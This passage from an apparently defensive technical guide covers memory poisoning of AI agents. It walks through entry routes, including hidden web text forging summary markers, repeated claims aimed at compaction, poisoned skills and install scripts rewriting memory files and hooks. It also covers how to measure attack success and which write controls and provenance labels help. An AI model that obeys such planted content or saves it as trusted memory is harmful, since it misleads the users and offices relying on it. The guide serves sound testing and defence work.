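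None of the incidents in this section clearly belongs to this route, but that is only weak reassurance. Every request that Microsoft reported explicitly asked for lasting storage, and the search queries it published for other security teams look for such wording. A link or email that simply stated a falsehood would not match them. If the falsehood later cost an office money, the office would probably record the loss as invoice fraud or a clerical error, and no one would inspect the agent's memory.

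### Compaction

An agent's software automatically compacts its history when the context fills up or the session ends, and the summary prompt and the model determine what goes into the summary. If the agent saves that summary, a sentence from any document in the session can enter memory without anyone deciding to keep it.

Summary prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the model's trouble with tracking sources makes this worse. Outsiders can also influence when the summary happens, because a document of the right length can push the agent over the threshold while the hostile passage is still in the context. This takes little text if the threshold is low. Dash and colleagues give a threshold of 2,200 characters for Hermes, which is less than a page. This route is open because of the shared context and the unchecked write, the same two flaws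 that they examine on the other routes.

The attack class that they assign to compaction relies on salience. The attacker repeats a claim throughout a document, verbatim or reworded, and the model takes the repetition as a sign of importance. In their test set, each claim appears at least three times, in different sections so that none stands out. A vendor, honest or not, does much the same thing by putting a new payment address in the header, the body, the footer and the attached invoice.

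*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates another way to poison a summary. For the demonstration, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents. At the end of each session, the service uses a model to summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions, then places the summary in the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. The default summary prompt includes an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, which helps attackers as well as travellers.

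The attack began when the victim asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page contained text, invisible to human readers, that imitated the markers the summary prompt uses to show where the conversation starts and ends. The model therefore treated the attacker's text as part of its own instructions. A fabricated exchange after this text repeated the same demands. The assistant behaved normally during the session because the hidden text was aimed only at the summary. The saved summary then contained an extra "validation goal". When the victim booked a trip some days later, the assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them.

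Unit 42 ran this proof of concept with Bedrock's Guardrails, a set of content filters, switched off. Amazon replied that the filters and a pre-processing step it already offers stop the attack. Unit 42 agrees that they can stop this specific attack and that the platform itself has no flaw, so Amazon had no patch to issue. The case gives anyone reviewing an agent a reason to check whether such filters are on and whether they also examine the text sent to the summariser. It also shows that the six attack classes do not cover every technique, since the forged markers largely served the purpose that repetition serves in the salience attack.

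### Learned procedures

Some agents write their own skills. After a task, the agent reviews what it did and decides whether the steps would be useful again. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful finish can each trigger this review. The agent then chooses which steps the skill contains. Unlike a retention rule, this route depends on how the task went, so no particular statement has to look worth saving.

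Dash and colleagues find that nothing inspects a skill before the agent writes it. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker gets the agent to take a harmful step during a legitimate task, for instance by including the step in a set-up guide. The task succeeds, and the agent saves the whole sequence as a skill. It cannot distinguish the steps it worked out itself from the one an outsider suggested.

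The last of the nine weaknesses concerns agents that keep improving their skills. Such an agent takes each run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the skill works, and it builds revisions around the existing steps. Later steps may depend on the harmful one, which makes it harder to remove. In the supply office, an order counts as a success when the system accepts the form, even if the account number is wrong, so every fraudulent payment would make the skill look better tested. Broad wording also spreads the damage. If the agent names the skill "ordering from vendors" instead of "ordering gloves", it may load the skill for every vendor on the list.

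The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues tested has no route of this kind, so they could study it only on Hermes, and the evidence for it comes from the laboratory. However, attackers have used a related route, publishing finished skills for others to install. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, classes poisoned agent tools, including skills, as "realized", meaning that the technique has been seen in real incidents. It lists OpenClaw's public hub as one place where attackers can distribute them and warns that such registries may be largely unregulated. On the map, a skills folder therefore has two entrances, the agent's own learning and installation by a user. They need different controls because an installed skill has an outside author from the start.

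### Files that programs write directly

All four routes go through the model, but a program with access to the agent's files can bypass it and write to memory directly.

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an attack named MemoryTrap. A user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. Packages from npm, a large public registry of JavaScript software, can run a script during installation, which developers use for routine set-up. Cisco's script overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed the global settings for hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, so that one hook added text to the context before every request.

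The changes outlasted the session, the project and a restart of the computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, which the model treated as highly authoritative. The script also altered the user's command line so that each launch of Claude Code switched automatic memory back on, even if the user had disabled it. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and the agent obeyed. After they planted false security rules and asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the source code and gave no warning. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, adds that one poisoned memory object can spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers to which a main agent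 delegates work.

In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. This lowers their authority, but a script running under the user's account can still edit the files. Anthropic's position is that it fully trusts the machine's user and the scripts they run, and that users must vet the packages they install. A good argument for this view is that an attacker who can run code on a computer can steal passwords without touching the agent's memory. But that argument concerns who is to blame for the initial break-in. An office that deletes the package and changes its passwords may believe the incident is over while the agent keeps giving bad advice based on its altered memory.

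Attackers have since tried something similar in a campaign called TrapDoor, which the security company Socket discovered. The Hacker News (2026) dates its first activity to 22 May 2026. The attackers placed more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, on npm and the equivalent registries for the programming languages Python and Rust. The packages stole cryptocurrency wallets, cloud credentials and login keys. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that they also planted altered instruction files for the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code, which read such files as standing guidance about a project. The OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says the assistants were hijacked through prompt injection,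 though the entry's summary is AI-generated. TrapDoor shows that criminals now target agents' instruction files, but the number of packages does not show how much of the theft went through an assistant, because the packages could steal credentials on their own.

### OWASP and MITRE categories

Two public lists name these attacks, and adding the names to a map makes reports from different suppliers easier to compare. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts. Its entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", covers hostile content that an agent keeps and continues to trust. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of the entry who also belongs to the Cisco team, assigns MemoryTrap to ASI06 and argues that hooks and local configuration files deserve the same scrutiny as memory files.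 *OWASP ASI06*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, adds two patterns that a map of single writes could miss. Many small falsehoods can gradually shift an agent's stored knowledge, and cooperating agents can pass a bad record to one another.

ATLAS uses finer categories. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) describes the general technique, which covers both saved memory and earlier messages in the same conversation thread. MITRE's *Memory* (AML.T0080.000) defines a narrower technique and describes a database for each user that ordinary conversation can change. That description fits ChatGPT and Gemini, and Microsoft used the code for the promotional links. It fits less well for a skill that an agent taught itself. Changes to instruction files and settings are closer to AML.T0081, "Modify AI Agent Configuration", and a poisoned skill from a registry falls under AML.T0110, which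 covers tool poisoning.

Two codes apply to the vendor's email. Before the agent reads it, the email matches MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), which covers planted content that a tool retrieves and explicitly includes false or misleading information. Once the agent has saved the claim, AML.T0080.000 applies. A supplier that has tested for only one of these has covered half of the attack. Neither list replaces the map, because a code identifies a kind of attack but doesn't show which event in a particular agent causes the write.

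### The supply-office agent on one page

The table below applies the procedure to the supply office. It assumes that the agent saves summaries, keeps a log of past orders, writes its own skills and runs on a computer where staff can install software.

| Store | Outside text that can reach it | Trigger | Who or what decides the content | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on vendors and preferences | Vendor emails, attachments and price pages | Text that seems worth keeping | The model, under a vague rule | Retention rule |
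| The same notes | Hidden orders in emails and documents, and links that open the agent with a request filled in | An order to save, sometimes delayed until the clerk replies | The author of the order | Direct instruction |
| Session summaries | Everything the agent read, including messages that had nothing to do with the order | The context fills up or the session ends | The summary prompt and the model | Compaction |
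| Log of past orders | Fake order histories, and false addresses already in the notes | An order goes through or fails, or a document resembles a past order | The model | Retention rule |
| Restocking skill | Steps from a vendor's ordering guide | A new workflow, a correction or a successful order | The model | Learned procedure |
| Installed skills | Skills from a public registry | A member of staff installs or updates one | The skill's author | Direct file write |
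| Instruction files, hooks and settings | Software packages and their installation scripts | A program changes the file | The program's author | Direct file write |
| Mailbox, which the agent searches again in later sessions | Messages from anyone who knows the address | A message arrives | The sender | None needed, because the text is already stored |

A reviewer is most likely to miss the rows in which nothing looks like a save. A log of calls to the memory tool would record the false address entering the notes, but it may miss a summary that the software writes by itself at the end of a session, and it would certainly miss an installation script that edits a file. Comparing all files before and after a session catches both, if the reviewer includes the settings. The settings matter because, in MemoryTrap, a clerk who had switched memory off would have found it on again at the next launch.

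The log of past orders is easy to overlook for another reason. Its entries come from the agent's own work, and every order that uses the false address adds another bad record. A reviewer who asks only which outsiders can write to the log may conclude that none can and miss these records.

When offices share a memory store, outside text can enter it through sources that don't appear in any one clerk's map. If the fuel depot and the motor pool use the same store as the supply office, text from any mailbox, web page or attachment their agents open can reach the supply office's agent. The map has to cover all three offices, and someone has to be responsible for updating it when one of them connects a new tool.

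## Measuring how often attacks succeed

A map of entry routes shows where outside text can get into an office's agent's memory, but not how often an attack along one of those routes ends in a wrong payment. Published tests report success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. The rates differ so much because researchers count different events as successes, and because some try much harder than others to break the agent.

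### Why a test within one session misses memory poisoning

Most tests of indirect prompt injection last a single session. In AgentDojo, a widely used framework from ETH Zurich, an agent works on an ordinary task and comes across hostile instructions in an email, a file or a web page. *Technical Blog*, a January 2025 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The test does not check what the agent has saved to memory.

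Suppose a tester sends the supply agent the email with the false payment address and asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent passes the test because it writes an accurate summary and makes no payment. But it may also have saved the address to memory, and if so, it would send next Monday's payment to the fraudster.

Testing only the first session can underrate an attack that succeeds more often in later ones. Yang and colleagues planted text in one tool result and counted immediate and later successes. They then had an LLM rewrite the text to work better in later sessions. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from each session, the immediate success rate fell from 21% to 10%, but the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the text in some later session rose from 15% to 40%.

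### A two-stage test

A test for memory poisoning has to separate the planting from the effect. For the supply office it could run like this:

1. Fill the store with realistic records, keep a copy of it, and connect the agent to a dummy ordering system.
2. Plant the false claim through a channel that outsiders can use, such as a vendor's email, while the agent does routine work.
3. End the session, wait until the software has finished any summarising, and search the store for the claim in any wording.
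4. Delete the email from the mailbox and start a fresh session with a routine request. Log every record that the agent loads.
5. Check what the agent does, including the account number in each order form. A polite answer in the chat proves nothing about the form.
6. Restore the copy of the store and repeat with other requests, some about the vendor and some about unrelated matters. Run the same sequence with an honest email for comparison.

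Without the deletion in step 4, a wrong payment could come from the mailbox rather than from memory. The honest email in step 6 shows how often the agent gets an order wrong without any attack.

Ordinary code can check for an account number, but a planted preference or procedure is harder to recognise after the agent has reworded it. Researchers therefore usually have a second LLM judge whether the meaning survived. Dash and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with human decisions on a random sample, and an office should do the same.

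### Write rate, retrieval rate and later-action rate

The test yields three figures. The write rate is the share of attacks that leave hostile content in the store. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent loads that content. The later-action rate is the share of later sessions, or of runs, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. (A run is one planting together with all the sessions that follow it.)

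The three can be multiplied if each one counts only the cases that passed the step before:

end-to-end rate = write rate × retrieval rate given a write × later-action rate given retrieval

Some researchers calculate the later-action rate over all successful writes, including records the agent never loaded. That rate already accounts for retrieval, so the end-to-end rate is the write rate times the later-action rate.

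"ASR" (attack success rate) and "RSR" (retrieval success rate) have no fixed meaning, so anyone who compares papers has to check the definitions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a study of "sleeper" memory poisoning, uses neither abbreviation. In this kind of attack, a planted record lies dormant until a later request makes it relevant.

| Quantity | Dash and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Pulipaka and colleagues |
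|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the planting session | Not reported | ASR | Not reported |
| Write rate | ASR | ISR | IR |
| Retrieval rate | Not reported separately | RSR, over all later sessions | RR, given a write |
| Later-action rate | RSR, given a write | BRT (per session) and BR (per run), over all attacks | AUR, given retrieval |

A supplier who quotes "an RSR of 17%" could therefore mean either that the agent rarely loads a bad record or that it rarely follows the instructions in one.

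### Two agents on the same model

MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark, has 3,240 attack cases covering the six attack classes described earlier and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running code. In each case, the benchmark plants one text, inspects the agent's memory store and then gives the agent a related request in a new session. OpenClaw and Hermes both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. The average write rate was 34% on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. After a successful write, OpenClaw acted on the record in 17% of cases and Hermes in 65%.

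The averages conceal large differences between attack classes. In the table below, each end-to-end rate is the product of the two figures before it.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write rate | Later action given a write | End to end | Hermes: write rate | Later action given a write | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
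| Repetition aimed at the summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a skill | No such route | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

The write rate alone is misleading, as conditional commands show. These commands take effect once the user gives an everyday reply. OpenClaw and Hermes saved them about equally often, but the attack worked end to end in 9% of cases on OpenClaw and about 70% on Hermes. The gap comes from how the agents load memory. Once a bad record is saved, Hermes always has it in context, while OpenClaw is affected only if it looks the record up.

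Hermes also saves more freely than OpenClaw, because its retention rule is looser and it compacts sooner. The effect is greatest for plausible false facts, such as the vendor's false payment address. These led to a later action in about 1 in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than 1 in 4 on Hermes.

That doesn't make OpenClaw the better choice for every office. Hermes saves and loads so much information because this helps with long tasks. Dash and colleagues see a tension between making memory useful and keeping it safe. An agent that seldom consults its notes is harder to poison, but the clerk may have to repeat the office's preferences.

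The benchmark's rates may not hold for other models or in real use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the testers supplied the hostile text as a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real email arrives through a tool call, perhaps without that warning, so the rates in real use could be higher. Every follow-up request concerned the topic of the planted record, so the end-to-end rates apply only to sessions in which that topic comes up.

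### What happens over many sessions

The supply office places an order every week, so a single follow-up session can't show whether a bad record fades or spreads. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo, a test suite of 155 sequences, each with 3 to 60 tasks that an agent works through while its memory keeps changing. They tested five memory systems, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the 93 sequences that stay within one field of work, such as banking or travel, a single poisoned tool result led the agent to act for the attacker later in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Optimising the poisoned text raised the range to 30% to 71%. A second model wrote the optimised text from a description of the memory system, testing drafts on separate practice tasks. After each round, it revised the draft based on whether the planted content had been lost in storage, never loaded, or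 loaded and ignored. The finished texts also worked on three other models, though better on some than on others.

The traces show why an office needs both the store inspection and the later sessions. Graphiti, which stores memory as a graph of people, things and their relations, kept some form of the planted content in 98% of runs but loaded it in only a third of later sessions. It saves each session in full but returns only short facts about relations. In one banking run, the store held the hostile text word for word, but the returned facts left it out. An agent that loads the content may still not act on it. When GPT-5.4 mini used Graphiti, it loaded optimised content in 38% of later sessions and acted on it in 0.3%.

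All these runs began with an empty memory, which is realistic for an agent's first week but rarely after that. Yang and colleagues therefore filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and then repeated 31 longer sequences, which mix all four fields of work. The retrieval rates here cover all later sessions, whether or not the write succeeded.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate, empty start | Retrieval rate, after harmless history | Runs with a later action, empty start | Runs with a later action, after harmless history |
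|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 60% | 45% |

The write rates barely changed, so the history had its effect at retrieval, where the planted record had to compete with hundreds of harmless ones for a limited number of places. Letta changed most. It keeps a small block of core memory that it loads in every session. When the store started empty, the planted text often got into that block and was loaded in every later session, which gave Letta the highest later-action rate per session of the five systems (14%). After the harmless history, the rate was zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing records influenced what Letta promoted to the block. The other four systems kept their order, so the ranking changed only because Letta fell from first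 place to last.

A supplier could truthfully cite the second test when advertising Letta, but an office that started with an empty memory store would be vulnerable to attack in the first weeks. The office should test Letta with an empty store and with one like it would have after several months of use.

An attack's success rate can be measured per session or per run, so reports should be checked for which one they use. After the harmless history, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% of later sessions, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs. The per-run rate is the relevant one for a fraudster who needs only one large payment.

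### How much depends on the model and on the request

Pulipaka and colleagues compared how six models responded to an attack that needs only a document, such as a news article or a legal filing. The attacker hides an instruction in the document to get the assistant to save an invented fact about its user. The researchers searched for a reusable template for this instruction by having one LLM write drafts and another explain why some failed, then keeping the drafts that worked best across many documents. The attacker can also reword the invented fact to resemble requests the user is likely to make, so that the assistant retrieves it when it searches its memory.

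The write tests used 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal. In 200 of them, the goal concerned the agent's actions, such as where it sends files. When the model controlled its own memory tool, write rates for these goals ranged from 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% on GPT-5.4. When a separate program decided what to save, the range fell to 5.5% to 82.5%.

For the later stages, the researchers added the planted records to a memory that also held harmless ones. Otherwise they would have had almost no data on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had saved only 15 of the records about actions. When the request was close to the record's topic, the memory system loaded the record in 94% to 98% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of those sessions. When the request was unrelated, the system loaded the record in only 13% to 18% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 6% to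 17% of those. An office that tests only with random requests will therefore miss most of the danger, because clerks use the supply agent to order things and will sooner or later make a request close to the record's topic.

Multiplying the stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the separate memory program and a related request, gives 5.5% × 94% × 60%, or about 3%. This is at the bottom of the study's range of end-to-end rates for goals about the agent's actions and related requests, which runs from 3% to 66%. Nearly all of this model's protection came from refusing to save bad records. Once a bad record was in its context, the model obeyed it more often than not, so the low overall rate would offer little assurance against records that bypass the model on their way into memory, as with the installation script in Cisco's MemoryTrap.

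The surrounding software also affects the write rate. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything in a set-up that imitated ChatGPT and much less in ones that imitated Claude or Gemini. A write rate therefore applies only to a complete configuration, and an office can't take it from a model's data sheet.

Two of the study's numbers are easy to misread. On the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude, the attack planted its record in 24 of 25 attempts each, but the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The result shows that real products are vulnerable, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. The other number, 60% to 89%, is defined in two ways. In the paper's results, it is a share of sessions in which the agent had loaded the record, but the abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the ICML conference website presents it as a share of successful injections.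 The two shares are close for related requests, because the agent nearly always loads the record, but they would be far apart for unrelated ones.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance to that list. An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

NIST's January 2025 tests with AgentDojo showed that attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than a benchmark's standard attacks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded in 11% of cases. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, and the rate rose to 81%. Attacks written for AgentDojo's simulated office also worked in its travel, Slack and banking environments.

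Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The attacks must have worked far less often on some tasks than on others, and NIST accordingly recommends reporting each task separately. An average could combine a harmless email that the agent always sends with a ransom attack that it rarely completes.

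Models have become much harder to trick since then, at least with known attacks. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September 2026 card for those models, notes a further improvement. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites the October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and puts the success rate against Google's recent Gemini models below 1% for attacks carried over from Gray Swan's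 public competition. These figures measure how often prompt injection succeeds, not how often attackers manage to write to an agent's memory.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then attacked their own company's models. Their attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that had 20 tries each and shared notes and a list of the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the group had to make the target call an unrelated tool with exactly the right arguments. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. None of the three weaker Gemini models that attacked the same target succeeded in any scenario within 150 tries. If no attack succeeds in a test, the reason may therefore be that the attacker was too weak.

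Two conditions made the test hard for the models. Google's defences outside the model were turned off, and the tool calls were harmless in themselves, so a model could not recognise the attack by the damage it would do. The second condition also applies to the supply office, because a new account number does not look harmful.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with injections collected mostly from live websites. Unchanged, these succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven agents read them. When the injections were revised after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. Agents resisted better when the attacker wanted them to change something, for example by placing an order or saving a record, than when the attacker wanted only a false answer. For attacks seeking a change, the success rate was 8% against Claude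 Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5 and at least 59% against each of the other five.

Defences also need to be tested against attacks that adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a filter that stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of adaptive ones through. Pulipaka and colleagues used a carefully tuned warning in the system prompt to cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 wrote false preferences and beliefs to memory to 6%. The rate rose again to 65% when the attacker could practise against the warning.

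Tailoring an attack to a defence doesn't always make it more successful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on Progent, a defence that restricts tool calls from outside the model. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging, but only one hand-made attack was tested. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist injections. Its adaptive attacker mostly failed to achieve even one success that it could learn from, and the paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

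In the laboratory, Chen and colleagues' attacker sees how the agent reacted to each attempt, while a fraudster who emails a supply office learns at most whether money arrives. But OpenClaw and Hermes are open-source, so the fraudster can install a copy at home and practise on it without alerting anyone. The optimised texts in MemoryDojo were developed in much this way, on practice tasks that differed from the final test.

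### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose the supply office runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same chance p of success and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

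If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For Claude Opus 5, zero successes in 129 browser scenarios would therefore allow a true rate of up to about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial.

If the agent reads 10,000 outside messages a month and one in a thousand is an attack, it meets ten attacks a month, or 120 a year. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. With persistent memory, one success may be enough to do serious damage, since a single saved address cost the base 60,000 dollars in twelve weeks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 trials without a success, more than nine times the number of attack cases in MPBench.

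The trials also have to be independent. If the office sends ten different emails thirty times each, it has 300 results but has learned about only ten attacks. It learns more by varying the wording, the entry route, the request and the content of the store than by repeating the same email.

The formula assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and running more trials does not remove that assumption. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the weaker attackers succeeded in none of 100 scenarios, which by the formula would put the true rate below 3%, but the stronger attacker reached 13% with the same number of tries. A result of "no successes in 300" means little unless the supplier also states who attacked, with which model and with how many tries per scenario. A fraudster who finds a text that works on a practice copy of the agent can send it to every office that runs the same agent,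 and that month's ten hostile messages may then all be copies of it.

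## Controlling what the agent is allowed to save

When an agent saves whatever seems relevant, the model chooses what goes into memory, and the test results show that its choices are unreliable. An office can take most of these choices away from the model, and the table below lists seven ways to do so, roughly from strongest to weakest. None of them stops a program from editing the agent's files directly, as Cisco's MemoryTrap did, so the office must also restrict access to those files.

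| Control | Write routes it closes | What still gets in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persistence | All four | Messages that the agent finds again in the mailbox | Staff repeat their preferences in every session |
| Memory limited to one task or user | None, but a bad record reaches fewer sessions | Anything the agent reads during that task or for that user | Colleagues can't share what the agent has learned |
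| Typed fields instead of free text | Compaction and learned procedures | False values that fit a field | The office loses notes that fit no field |
| Writes only from authenticated users | Retention rules, compaction, learned procedures, and direct instructions in emails or web pages | Pre-filled links, and claims from deceived or dishonest users | The agent stops learning on its own |
| Source labels kept through compaction | None, but outside text can't pass as the user's own | Outside claims, marked as such | The developer has to rebuild the memory software |
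| Human confirmation | Any route that leads through the confirmation screen, if the person really checks | Claims that look right to the person | Staff time |
| Automatic filters | Part of the direct-instruction and compaction routes | Most plausible lies | The filter also blocks harmless records |

### Saving less

An agent without persistent memory has no stored records for an attacker to poison. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested the effect of going without memory by using a control that rejects every new record. It blocked every attack, but when a task depended on a genuine update, the agents got only 2.2% of the answers right. The supply office would lose less, because the vendor register and the ordering system already hold most of the facts that change. It would mainly lose preferences, such as the one for coated gloves.

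A milder choice is to keep memory but restrict each record to one user or one task. The MINJA attack relied on a memory bank shared by all users, so giving each user a separate store defeats it. Separate stores don't stop the vendor's email, however. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can still reach a private store through web pages, shared documents and emails that its owner's agent reads. (This attack paper has the same title as the benchmark by Gao and colleagues.) Deleting all records at the end of each order would limit the false payment address to a single payment, but the agent would then start each order with no saved information about the office.

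Typed fields restrict what a record can contain. A field for delivery time that accepts only a number from 1 to 60 cannot hold an instruction to skip a check, but a store made up only of such fields cannot hold a session summary or a skill either. Lin and colleagues describe such a system, PerMIT, which passes values from outside through a fixed set of memory operations. The benchmark by Gao and colleagues offers only indirect evidence for this approach. Without any defence, agents that stored text in whole chunks later gave the attacker's answer in 68% of cases, compared with 57% for agents that split it into single facts. Those facts were still free sentences, so typed fields may do better.

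A field for account numbers would accept either the vendor's number or the fraudster's, so the office should leave that field out and have the agent look up the number in the vendor register each time.

### Deciding who may write

Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write policies that define what an agent may store, and separating outside content from the authenticated user's input. In the strict version, the software saves something only when a logged-in user asks, and it copies the value from what the user typed instead of letting the model word the record. This disables the retention rule, saved summaries and self-taught skills.

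The software must also confirm that the user made the request. The promotional links that Microsoft found arrived as the user's own message, and the attack on Gemini turned an everyday reply into permission to save. A separate form or button for saving avoids both problems, as long as no link or document can fill it in or trigger it.

A login proves who typed a claim but not that the claim is true. If a clerk copies an account number from a fraudulent email in good faith, the damage is the same as if the agent had read the email itself. When Gao and colleagues planted false records through the user's own messages, agents later gave the attacker's answer in 61% of cases, compared with 64% when the records were planted through tool results.

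### Keeping track of the source

If an agent does save outside text, the record has to show where the text came from. Agents often lose this information during compaction, when they summarise the conversation. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine coding agents. Five of them merge the conversation into one block of text before summarising it and mark each speaker with a written label. A file or web page can contain a fake label, which led these agents to attribute the attacker's words to the user in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep the speaker of each message in a separate field that message text cannot alter, and they made this error in none of 60 trials.

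An office can ask its supplier which design an agent uses. Developers can fix the vulnerable design by neutralising anything in outside text that looks like a label. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check in ordinary code that compares each claim the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate claims. A rule in the summary prompt against following injected instructions stopped only 13% to 25%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly everything, but it also relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. Four further rounds of compaction seldom changed the outcome, so the first summary is the one to protect.

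A saved summary usually mixes several sources, and the software needs a rule for labelling the result. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose that a summary may preserve information but must never raise its authority:

authority of a claim ≤ min(authority of source 1, …, authority of source n)

They use six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Suppose the supply agent has sent payment for an order to the false address and then saves a note that the address works. The note is based on the agent's own order history and the vendor's email. The email has the lower level, external, so the note is external too, however many successful orders follow. The mailbox search may be a trusted tool, but its results take the level of the messages it finds.

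The rule works only if ordinary software assigns the labels, based on the channel through which the text arrived. A model can't reliably assign its own labels. In test cases derived from AgentDojo, the summarising models rewrote outside content as the user's history or an established workflow 96% to 100% of the time. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that neither inspecting the content nor tracing its lineage is a sound defence once rewriting has disguised the source. The software therefore has to label the origin when it writes the record.

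According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), each record should include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the text was transformed, a confidence level and an update history. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the source label to the record so that the label persists across sessions. Protecting labels from later tampering requires signatures, which are a storage control.

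A label does not keep the false address out of the store. It helps only if a later check blocks payment to an account whose only source is an email.

### Asking a person

Human confirmation can stop a lie that software misses, but only if the person sees more than the agent's own account. The confirmation screen should show the old value, the new value, the original message and the entry in the vendor register. Lin and colleagues report that PerMIT ties each confirmation to an exact value and a specific tool. A clerk would therefore approve one account number for one order form, and the agent could not reuse that approval for anything else.

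The software also has to log the confirmation as an event in the user interface. Xu and colleagues tested records that falsely claimed the user had confirmed them, and their system ignores these claims because it checks only the log. They do not cover attacks that trick a real user into confirming, which are probably the more likely way for this control to fail in an office.

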